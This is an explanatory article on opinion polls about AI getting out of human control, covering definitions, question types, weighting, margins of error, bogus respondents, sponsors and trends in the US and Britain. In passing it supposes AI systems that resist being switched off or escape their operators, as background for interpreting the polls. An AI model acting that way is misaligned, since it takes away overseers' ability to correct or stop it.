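# Public opinion polls on AI getting out of human control

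## What the polls ask and how they are made

In public opinion polls on AI getting out of human control, pollsters ask people whether AI systems could escape the people who run them, threaten human survival or end the human race. A few of these polls date from before 2023, but pollsters began asking regularly that year, soon after ChatGPT made the technology familiar. Most of the published polls cover the United States, and some cover Britain. Few questions on this exact subject have been asked in the same words in many countries.

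The results look contradictory. In 2023 polling by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reported in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 4% of Americans thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. In the same research, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes other polls from spring 2023. YouGov found 46% concerned about AI causing human extinction, and Reuters/Ipsos found 61% who believed that AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which 84% of likely voters agreed with a statement about losing control of AI. All the figures except the last come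 from about six weeks in 2023, so a change in public mood cannot explain the spread between them.

### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, defines it similarly and adds that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that ignores an instruction or makes something up falls well short of this definition.

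Specialists have not settled on one definition of losing control of AI, so a poll question that uses only that phrase leaves each respondent to decide how severe and lasting a loss it means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, policy papers and research, and found that they differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether people could ever take control back. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. Stix and colleagues instead proposed a scale that runs from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control to a "strict" form as severe and permanent as human extinction.

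Polls also mix loss of control with four other ideas. One is human extinction, the most extreme possible result of losing control, and experts disagree on whether it is plausible at all. A respondent can expect AI to get out of control and still expect humanity to survive. Another is misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Misuse could also cause extinction, for example if someone used an AI that was fully under their control to help make a deadly pathogen. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because someone could deliberately instruct a system to resist control, and the International AI Safety Report counts that as one way of losing control.

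AI does not have to be smarter than humans to get out of human control. Some of the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected do require this, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A person may also expect AI to become smarter than people and still expect people to keep control of it.

Gradual dependence is the hardest of the four to keep separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive" loss of control for cases where society gradually relies on AI for its decisions until humans lose control, but its chapter on loss of control excludes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes them. A respondent who pictures an office that cannot work without its software and one who pictures a machine that resists being switched off can both tell a pollster that they fear losing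 control. In an early survey on the AI Impacts list, which asked the same people about several of these ideas, 63% expected AI to control too much of everyday life, 52% expected it to become smarter than humans, and 51% expected humans to be unable to control it.

### The types of question

Pollsters use six main forms of question. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Example | What the answer commits the respondent to |
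|---|---|---|
| Concern | "How worried are you that people will lose control of AI?" | Some degree of worry. A person can worry about an outcome they think improbable. |
| Likelihood | "How likely is it that people will lose control of AI by 2050?" | A rough probability, within a stated period. |
| Possibility | "Could people ever lose control of AI?" | A chance above zero, however small. |
| Ranking | "Which is most likely to end civilisation: nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change or AI?" | AI ahead of the other items, or behind them. The size of each danger stays open. |
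| Agree/disagree | "AI will escape human control unless governments act." | Acceptance of the whole statement, including its "unless". |
| Forced choice | "Which is closer to your view: companies can keep AI under control, or they cannot?" | A preference between two positions, perhaps neither of them the respondent's own. |

One person could answer "somewhat worried", "very unlikely", "yes, it could happen" and "nuclear war" to four different poll questions without being inconsistent. A headline writer could then describe that person as alarmed or unconcerned about AI, depending on the question chosen.

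Some surveys use more than one form of question because each measures something different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The audience was told to assume that AI development would continue largely unimpeded, so the answers are forecasts for that case only. The survey also asked whether people agreed with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who puts the probability at 2% can fully agree with that statement. Agree/disagree questions are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says.

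Press reports sometimes present answers to one type of question as answers to another. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans in a July 2023 survey believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, which sounds like the result of a possibility question. According to AI Impacts, the question was about concern, and the figure appears to be the sum of 24% "extremely", 19% "very" and 33% "somewhat" concerned.

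### Panels, weights and the margin of error

Most of these polls survey members of a standing panel online. For a probability panel, the pollster recruits members at random from the population. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew Research Center's head of methods, says in its May 2026 *Q&A* on threats to polling that Pew draws addresses at random from a list of all US homes and writes to them by post, and that nobody can volunteer. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, by web or phone. People join an opt-in panel by signing up, often through an advertisement that promises a reward. Opt-in polls cost less and are common in this field.

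Neither kind of panel matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If a sample has too few young men, each young man in it counts as more than one person. In the poll behind YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which drew on the company's opt-in panel, the weights ran from 0.052 to 6.269. The most heavily weighted respondent therefore counted about 120 times as much as the least.

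Weighting makes the sample more representative and the estimate less precise. The usual measure of precision is the margin of error. If a pollster drew sample after sample at random, 95% of them would give a result within that margin of the figure for the whole population. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98 / √n

A simple random sample of 1,007 respondents would have a margin of error of 3.09 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for its June 2026 sample of that size. The difference reflects the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling method increase the variance of an estimate over that of a simple random sample. Because the margin grows with the square root of the variance, the implied design effect is (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85. This gives an effective sample size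 of about 545 (1,007 / 1.85), meaning the poll is as precise as a simple random sample of that many people. A party or age group that makes up a quarter of the sample has twice the margin of error.

A reader can often check a poll's margin of error. A common approximation for the design effect is one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, when their mean is one. YouGov gives a standard deviation of 0.891, so the design effect is about 1.79. With 1,122 respondents, that yields the 3.9-point margin YouGov reports. Weighting has a similar effect on the margins of probability panels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points for 1,320 adults.

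A margin of sampling error measures the chance variation in random samples, but an opt-in panel is not randomly drawn from the population. The American Association for Public Opinion Research calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading", in guidance that Langer Research (2026) quoted in conference slides. People who sign up for paid online surveys may feel differently about technology from everyone else. YouGov weighted its 2025 sample by sex, age, race, education, voting record and party, none of which measures how a person feels about computers. A larger sample would shrink the reported margin but would not remove any resulting bias.

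The margin of error also leaves out errors caused by the questionnaire, whichever panel the pollster uses. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew experiment on 11,114 opt-in respondents, a sample so large that its margin would be around one or two points. On a question offering two positions on undocumented immigrants, 43% chose the stricter position when it was listed first and 34% when it was listed second.

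### False answers in opt-in panels

Inattention explains part of that nine-point gap, and some of the inattention is deliberate. Opt-in panels attract what survey researchers call bogus respondents, people who rush through as many surveys as they can to collect the rewards. To find them, Pew included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Among the 11,114 respondents, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist, and 18% failed at least one of the four questions. Many bogus respondents say yes to nearly everything. In the full sample, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, compared with 1% of those who passed all four planted questions. In an earlier Pew comparison, the share who said yes that often was 8% for opt-in samples and 1% to 2% for probability panels.

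Insincere respondents distort rare opinions far more than common ones. Suppose that 5% of a sample say yes to everything. An opinion held by 2% of the sincere respondents will then appear at about 7%, more than three times its true level, while one held by 60% will appear at 62%. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explained that this result was almost certainly wrong. According to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, Pew asked its probability panel about the Holocaust and found very few young people who denied it. *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith* (Kennedy, Mercer and Lau, 2024)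 found that insincere answers were widespread in commercial opt-in samples in the United States, especially among respondents who said they were young or Hispanic.

In polls on AI, the least trustworthy figures are small shares giving extreme answers, such as those who call human extinction "extremely likely", because random clicking can inflate them. It can also inflate low results on ranking questions. If one respondent in ten clicked at random on a list of five threats, each threat would gain two percentage points from those clicks alone.

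A large majority can remain large even if many answers are false. The AI Policy Institute bought its June 2026 sample through Cint, the company whose marketplace also supplied Pew's experiment, and reduced the weight of respondents who failed attention checks. Even on the pessimistic assumption that 18% of its answers were false and all of those were "agree", about 80% of the sincere respondents must have agreed for the total to reach 84%.

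Opt-in polls are also more reliable than the Holocaust case suggests. Kennedy says in the Pew interview that their results can be close to those of probability polls on what all adults think about a familiar topic, and that badly weighted probability polls have been far off in recent elections.

### Who conducts the polls and who pays for them

A handful of organisations produce much of the American data. YouGov, a British company, uses its own opt-in panel. Ipsos, a French company, runs both opt-in and probability panels, so readers have to check which kind each poll used. The Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, surveys its own probability panel. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut interviews people by telephone. AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago that runs its own probability panel.

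Other polls come from advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute, which Axios says "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment", writes its own questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, has also commissioned a national survey. AI Impacts marks several sponsors on its list as possibly having an agenda and warns that some may publish a survey only if they like the results.

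A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, their wording and the figure that goes into the headline. Most of these choices are visible in the topline, the document that gives a poll's exact wording and overall percentages. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the item with 84% agreement combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it grows more powerful with the claim that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Respondents who doubted the first claim but supported the second could not answer them separately. The institute also reports that YouGov repeated a set of its questions in 2023 with identical wording and got closely similar results. This is evidence in favour of the institute's panel, but it does not test the wording, which was the same in both surveys.

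Published poll results can be incomplete even when no campaign group is involved. YouGov says it left 63 questions out of its August 2025 results, so readers cannot tell which of them came earlier in the survey and influenced later answers. A sponsor's cause also does not predict its results. Rethink Priorities, which AI Impacts lists among the groups that may have an agenda, published the 4% figure.

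## Repeated surveys: changes over time and differences between countries

Few pollsters have asked similar samples the same question more than once, which is necessary to find out whether people have become more afraid of AI. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* names two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources for trends in American attitudes. One is about losing jobs to automation and the other is about whether robots will surpass human intelligence, so neither covers AI getting out of human control.

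YouGov has also repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The results are the fullest American record of opinion on a subject close to loss of control, although the question does not specify whether misuse or loss of control would cause human extinction.

### The American series

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
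|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

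Concern fell after 2023 and then recovered. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned in both of its April 2023 polls, and 43% in November. The marketing website MarketingProfs, citing YouGov's research, reported a figure of 36% a year later.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is

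margin = 1.96 × √(D × (p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂))

where D is the design effect, p₁ and p₂ are the two results, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. A design effect of 1.7 is typical of these polls. With 43% of 1,989 people and 36% of 1,110, the margin comes to about 4.6 points. The fall was seven points, or at least six if rounding exaggerated it.

The rise in 2025 is less certain. Concern was 37% in March (YouGov, 2025) and 43% in June, which YouGov (2025) described as an increase. That six-point rise only just exceeds the margin of error for the comparison, which is about 5.4 points. Other answers moved in the same direction, which makes a real change more likely. For example, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 40% to 47% over the same months. The next figure, 45% (YouGov, 2026), also suggests a real rise, because it is nine points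 above the low of late 2024 and the margin of error for that difference is about 5.3 points.

The apparent trend therefore depends on the starting date, because concern has risen clearly since December 2024 but is almost the same as it was in April 2023.

About as many Americans were worried in April 2026 as in November 2023 that AI would end the human race, but fewer were unconcerned and more were unsure. The share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38%, and the share who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%. The nine-point drop in the unconcerned share is about twice its margin of error.

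### How comparable the polls are

In the poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov first asked two other questions, one about how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and one about a six-month pause in some AI development. The pause question mentioned an open letter in which technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism that these questions might have frightened people, YouGov ran the smaller poll of 7–11 April without the intelligence question and with the pause question later. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and it did not put the concern question to the 10% who had called extinction by AI "impossible".

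The result was again 46%. This is good evidence that the original order did not inflate the figure much, though YouGov changed several things at once and the effects could have cancelled out. For example, removing the warning about profound risks might have lowered concern, while a long list of ways humanity could end might have raised it.

The order of questions changed again in later polls. In March 2025, respondents first rated their concern about 15 possible harms of AI, from deepfakes to new weapons, and said whether anyone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Concern about extinction was still among the lowest in the series, although such a list might be expected to raise it. In 2026, the extinction question came directly after one about whether people trusted military leaders or AI systems more with decisions about deadly force. That may have made respondents think of machines killing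 people, which could account for part of the 45%. YouGov left 103 questions out of its published results for March 2025 and 55 out of those for 2026, so the full order is unknown.

Some samples represent all adults and others only adult citizens. YouGov notes that the two populations overlap heavily, and this difference probably matters less than question order.

The wording of a question affects the level of concern. In the April 2023 repeat, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned. Later in the survey, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so, although either would bring about the general outcome. YouGov connects this with the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it. Something similar may have happened in February and March 2026,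 when a YouGov survey of 2,177 Americans found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI a few weeks later. The gap is small enough to be chance, but since AI is a technology, the broader question should logically have found at least as much concern. Because the wording stayed nearly the same throughout the AI series, changes in concern across the series are more informative than the level.

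### Which Americans became more worried

The largest known change is among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026), the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals would exceed the margin of error, about ten points, even if each survey had included only 300 liberals. If liberals make up three in ten adults, their rise alone would add almost six points to the national figure.

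The division may be recent. In April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a gap well within the margin of error for groups of that size. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. However, a gap between liberals and conservatives can be wider than one between the parties. YouGov's earlier survey about "a technology" ending the human race also suggested a partisan difference, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

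By September, the parties differed clearly on the broader question of how serious the risks of AI are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that, in a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. This supports the idea that AI has become more partisan, but the question covers every kind of risk and does not separately measure fear of extinction or of losing control of AI.

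The difference between age groups also changed. In the April 2023 repeat, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In April 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. Because the groups are small, each percentage could be off by about eight points, so the 31-point change in the gap has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Insincere answers, which Kennedy and colleagues found to be especially common among respondents who said they were young, could have inflated the 60%, but they are a less likely explanation for the rise among older people.

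People who used AI more were also more worried, at least at first. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, against 37% of those who never used them. Both groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more anxious about every threat. Age may explain part of this difference, if the young people who worried more also used AI more. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Unfamiliarity with AI is therefore a poor explanation for the fear.

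Concern about the end of the human race rose by eight points between March 2025 and April 2026, but not because more people expected AI to surpass human intelligence. Over the same period, the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or very likely to become so, fell from 38% to 30%.

YouGov's list of harms includes "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", which is closer to loss of control than the extinction question is. The share of respondents who were very concerned about it rose from 47% in the 2025 poll to 57% in the 2026 poll, while the total who were very or somewhat concerned barely changed, from 79% to 80%. The comparison is imperfect because each respondent in 2026 rated a random ten of the 15 harms, but the ten-point rise exceeds the margin of error of about six points. The item fits gradual dependence on AI better than it fits a system that escapes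 its operators, since managers who stop checking an AI's decisions could still start again.

### Did the warnings of 2026 raise concern?

The September 2026 polls appeared amid public warnings about AI. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described an American poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in Britain during a week of such warnings.

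These warnings may well have increased concern, but the timing of the polls cannot establish that they did. Most of the known recovery in the American series came earlier, with concern back at 43% by June 2025 and at 45% by April 2026. Pollsters are also more likely to ask about a danger when it is in the news. YouGov first asked its question in April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, so it has no earlier figure to compare with the 46%. The later fall to 36% is consistent with warnings frightening people only for a while, but also with people getting used to ChatGPT.

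The difference between liberals and conservatives makes a simple explanation even harder. If both groups heard the same warnings, something else must explain why only liberals ended up more concerned than in 2023. They may have trusted the people giving the warnings more, or reacted to other events. A pollster could separate some of these explanations by interviewing the same people before and after a warning, or by showing a warning to a random half of a sample. Without such a design, a September poll with its own wording adds little to the trend. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but because the wording differs, the gap between that figure and YouGov's 45% from April doesn't show that concern rose.

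### Britain

An older British series began well before ChatGPT. YouGov gave people a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose up to three that they thought most likely. In 2016, 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence. The figure was 7% in February 2022, but YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) put it at 17%. AI was the only cause on the list to gain in those 15 months, though it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

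Two events came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the series cannot show the effect of each one separately. They were the release of ChatGPT and a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The share of Britons who thought human extinction was likely in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten. But as Britons' views on what might cause it changed, more of them wanted the government to prepare. In 2023, 64% wanted it to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016.

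Knowing that people put a cause in their top three also reveals little about how they rank those three. In tables from YouGov (2022), 27% of 1,747 British adults thought technology (such as AI or nuclear weapons) was the more likely source of an extinction event, while 51% chose an environmental cause. Yet at least 55% must already have put nuclear war in their top three in February 2022, since only AI gained afterwards. Many people evidently included nuclear war among their three choices while thinking an environmental disaster more likely.

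Despite the rise in the ranking, Britons still associated AI more with its effects on everyday things such as jobs and society than with extinction. When YouGov asked in spring 2023 what came to mind first about AI, 52% said these everyday effects and 17% said its risks to human survival. The proportions were about the same after six months of prominent discussion. In the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported 50% and 18%.

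Later British polls asked different questions, so none extends the series. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years without showing them a list. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, about as many as would mention natural disasters. This is about half the 2023 figure, but it does not show that concern halved, because people recognise more threats on a list than they think of unaided. YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, but its question named no other dangers and also covered threats less severe than extinction.

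In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov asked Britons on 10 September 2026 whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is close to asking whether it is possible, though "realistic" is stricter than "possible". Respondents have to decide for themselves how strict, so one person may consider a 1% chance of everyone dying realistic enough to plan for while another considers it remote. If YouGov repeated the question in the same words, it could track changes in how seriously people take the idea.

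YouGov's British update that month reported increasing worry about the "impact" of AI. That word covers jobs, schools and privacy as well as survival, so worry about AI's impact could grow without any change in fear of losing control.

### Comparisons between countries

YouGov has also used its ranking question in several Western countries. In each country, between 9% and 16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. In the American poll of 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (YouGov, 2025). These figures are close to the British results from 2023.

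The countries are more alike than different, since far more respondents choose nuclear war than AI in all of them. For a result near 12% in a sample of about 1,100, the margin of error is around 2.5 points, and for the difference between two such samples it is about 3.5. The gap between 9% and 16% exceeds that margin, but two countries a few points apart could easily change places in another poll. A low figure for AI can also mean that people are more afraid of something else. Where a war is close by, respondents may choose nuclear weapons and a wider conflict without being any less worried about AI.

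Larger international surveys ask about attitudes to AI more generally. The Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The Ipsos AI Monitor asks, among other things, whether products that use AI make people nervous. These results don't measure concern about control, since a person could be nervous about scams or lost jobs without ever having thought about AI escaping control. The YouGov ranking is closer to the subject but covers only Western countries.

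YouGov's polls of Americans show that general worry about AI can rise without a similar rise in fear of extinction. The share who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025. Over almost the same months, the share concerned about AI ending the human race went from 36% to 37%.

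## How the wording changes the percentage

The table lists the poll questions that produced figures on American fear of AI ranging from 4% to 86%. The 2023 results come from AI Impacts and Rethink Priorities, the October 2025 results from Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, and the June 2026 results from the AI Policy Institute. Public First conducted the September 2026 poll for Politico, and The Express Tribune reported the results. Text in quotation marks is the pollsters' wording, and the rest is shortened or paraphrased.

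| Type | Pollster and date | Sample | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | "Threat to the existence of the human race" | 76% extremely, very or somewhat concerned |
| Likelihood | Public First, March 2023 | 2,052 Americans | Risk that advanced AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years (six options) | Median 1% |
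| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 adults | Percentage probability that AI leads to human extinction by 2100 | Median 15% |
| Likelihood | AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | 86% extremely, very or somewhat likely |
| Likelihood | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 63% very or somewhat likely |
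| Likelihood | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Likelihood | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Possibility | Axios/Morning Consult, August 2023 | 2,203 Americans | Is there a "threshold in the evolution of AI after which humans cannot take back control"? | 65% definitely or probably |
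| Ranking | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Most likely cause of human extinction (five threats and "Some other cause") | 4% AI |
| Agree/disagree | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 Americans | AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk | 61% agree |
| Agree/disagree | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% agree |
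| Agree/disagree | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | There is "a serious risk of losing control", and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% agree |
| Agree/disagree | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control | 82% agree |
| Forced choice | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory guardrails for advanced AI, or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |

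### How far polls differ when the wording is the same

These polls also differ in date, sample and question order, which can change the results a lot. Within seven weeks in the summer of 2023, three pollsters asked Americans whether they agreed with the same Center for AI Safety statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to AI Impacts, 55% agreed in YouGov's poll, 59% in Rethink Priorities' and 70% in the AI Policy Institute's. So a 15-point gap between two polls is weak evidence of a wording effect, but a 40-point gap is hard to explain without one.

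A split-ballot experiment avoids the problem by giving random halves of one sample different versions of a question. No two rows of the table form such an experiment, although the method is familiar in this field. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a 2018 American survey by an AI governance research centre, respondents in each of its experiments had an equal chance of getting any version. Even a plainly one-sided addition to a question can have no visible effect. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked about demolishing the East Wing of the White House, and half the sample also read a quotation from President Trump praising the project, but 26% approved in both halves.

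The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings in June 2026, but these were different questions about different policies. The institute also reports that it used split samples, but none of the AI questions in its topline has the note it uses when only some respondents answered a question.

The next best method is to ask the same people both versions of a question. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked respondents, in random order, whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and whether they supported it. It found that 59% agreed and 58% supported it, so the choice of verb made little difference, although other changes of wording have had much larger effects.

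### Possibility and concern

Axios and the polling company Morning Consult came closest to asking about loss of control itself. Of their respondents, 21% thought there was definitely a point after which humans could not take back control of AI, and 44% thought there probably was. A person could say yes and still expect AI never to reach that point, but the median answer among those who said yes was that it would do so in the "next five years". The four published answers add up to 100%, which suggests that people without an opinion had to guess.

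Axios and the AI Policy Institute's press release for its 2023 poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, both presented the poll's 76% figure as a belief instead of a concern. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* more accurately described that 76% of voters as worried.

The 76% is 30 points higher than the 46% who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov conducted both surveys, so a difference between panels is unlikely to explain the gap. The answer labels probably account for much of it. The institute's poll offered "extremely", "very" and "somewhat" concerned, then "not at all". The April poll offered two degrees of concern, then "not very" and "not at all". A slightly uneasy person could choose "not very concerned"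 in the April poll, but in the institute's poll the mildest answer short of "not at all" was "somewhat concerned". The top two labels drew similar shares, 43% in the institute's poll and 46% in the April poll.

Questions about concern are also hard to interpret because they combine how likely an outcome seems with how bad it would be. In an early survey on the AI Impacts list, 67% were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable", but only 51% expected humans to be unable to control it. YouGov's April 2023 repeat poll asked about nine threats to the human race. AI ranked seventh when respondents were asked how likely each threat was to end the human race, and fifth when they were asked how concerned they were. The percentages for AI were almost the same (44% and 46%), so the two kinds of question do not always give very different results.

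### Labels and numbers in likelihood questions

The AI Policy Institute has published two figures for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Its 2023 press release gives 83% in the opening line and 86% further down, and its home page still showed 83% in March 2026. The correct figure is 86%. AI Impacts lists the answers as 28% "extremely", 25% "very" and 33% "somewhat" likely, which add up to 86%. Rounding cannot explain the lower figure, because it could have raised each share by at most half a point, so the true total is at least 84.5%.

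Even the correct figure indicates less concern than it appears to. The statement was that AI "could" cause a catastrophic event, so a person could answer "very likely" and mean only that such an event is possible. A catastrophic event could also be far smaller than human extinction. Without the "somewhat likely" answers, the total falls to 53%.

The percentage reported from the Politico poll depends on which answers a reporter counts. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. A headline could therefore give 17%, 37% or 63%, and the newspaper rounded 63% up to "about two-thirds". None of the labels corresponds to a definite probability. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might call the risk moderate, or even significant, because so much is at stake. The published margin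 of error of 2.2 points is also too small. It matches the margin for a simple random sample of 2,064 people, with no allowance for weighting. With a typical design effect of 1.7, the margin would be 2.8 points.

Asking for a percentage avoids vague labels, but the result may depend on whether respondents choose from a list. In March 2023, Public First offered six options for the risk of extinction in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Eleven weeks later, Rethink Priorities asked people to give their own percentage for extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 26%. Public First's list, on which 1% was the third-lowest option, may explain part of the difference between the medians. Respondents who are unsure may assume the middle of a list is a normal answer, while people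 without a list tend to choose round numbers such as 10% or 50%.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) called such answers "very sensitive to framing" and argued that people's true estimates must be much lower than 15%, because they regard several other dangers as greater. If four dangers each had at least a 15% chance of ending humanity, the total could reach 60% or more, which few people would accept. But this argument assumes that people's estimates are consistent with each other, and many respondents may never have compared them.

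The percentage also depends on the period in the question. Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023 found 9% for ten years and 22% for fifty. Days earlier, YouGov's poll had set no time limit, and 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Conditions in the question matter as well. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards can give that answer without expecting any harm.

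### When the same people expect opposite things

Yahoo and YouGov asked people how likely they thought several statements about AI's future were. According to Android Central, 63% said it was very or somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% said it was very or somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents (23% if both figures were rounded up) must have called both likely.

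The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because AI could escape human control without being more intelligent than people. But in the first, people lose control because AI is "so intellectually advanced", and few respondents were likely to be thinking of an AI less intelligent than people. Another possible explanation is acquiescence, in which people tend to accept whatever they read. That would produce the pattern in the results, where between 53% and 64% called each of the five reported statements likely, even though one was about AI helping to cure cancer and another about AI destroying humanity.

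Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, probably explains only some of the cases in which respondents called both statements likely. In Pew's experiment with opt-in respondents, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. If a similar share of the Yahoo/YouGov sample had called everything likely, about 17% of the sample would still have called both statements likely for some other reason.

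I would expect many of the remaining respondents to have read "somewhat likely" as "quite possible".

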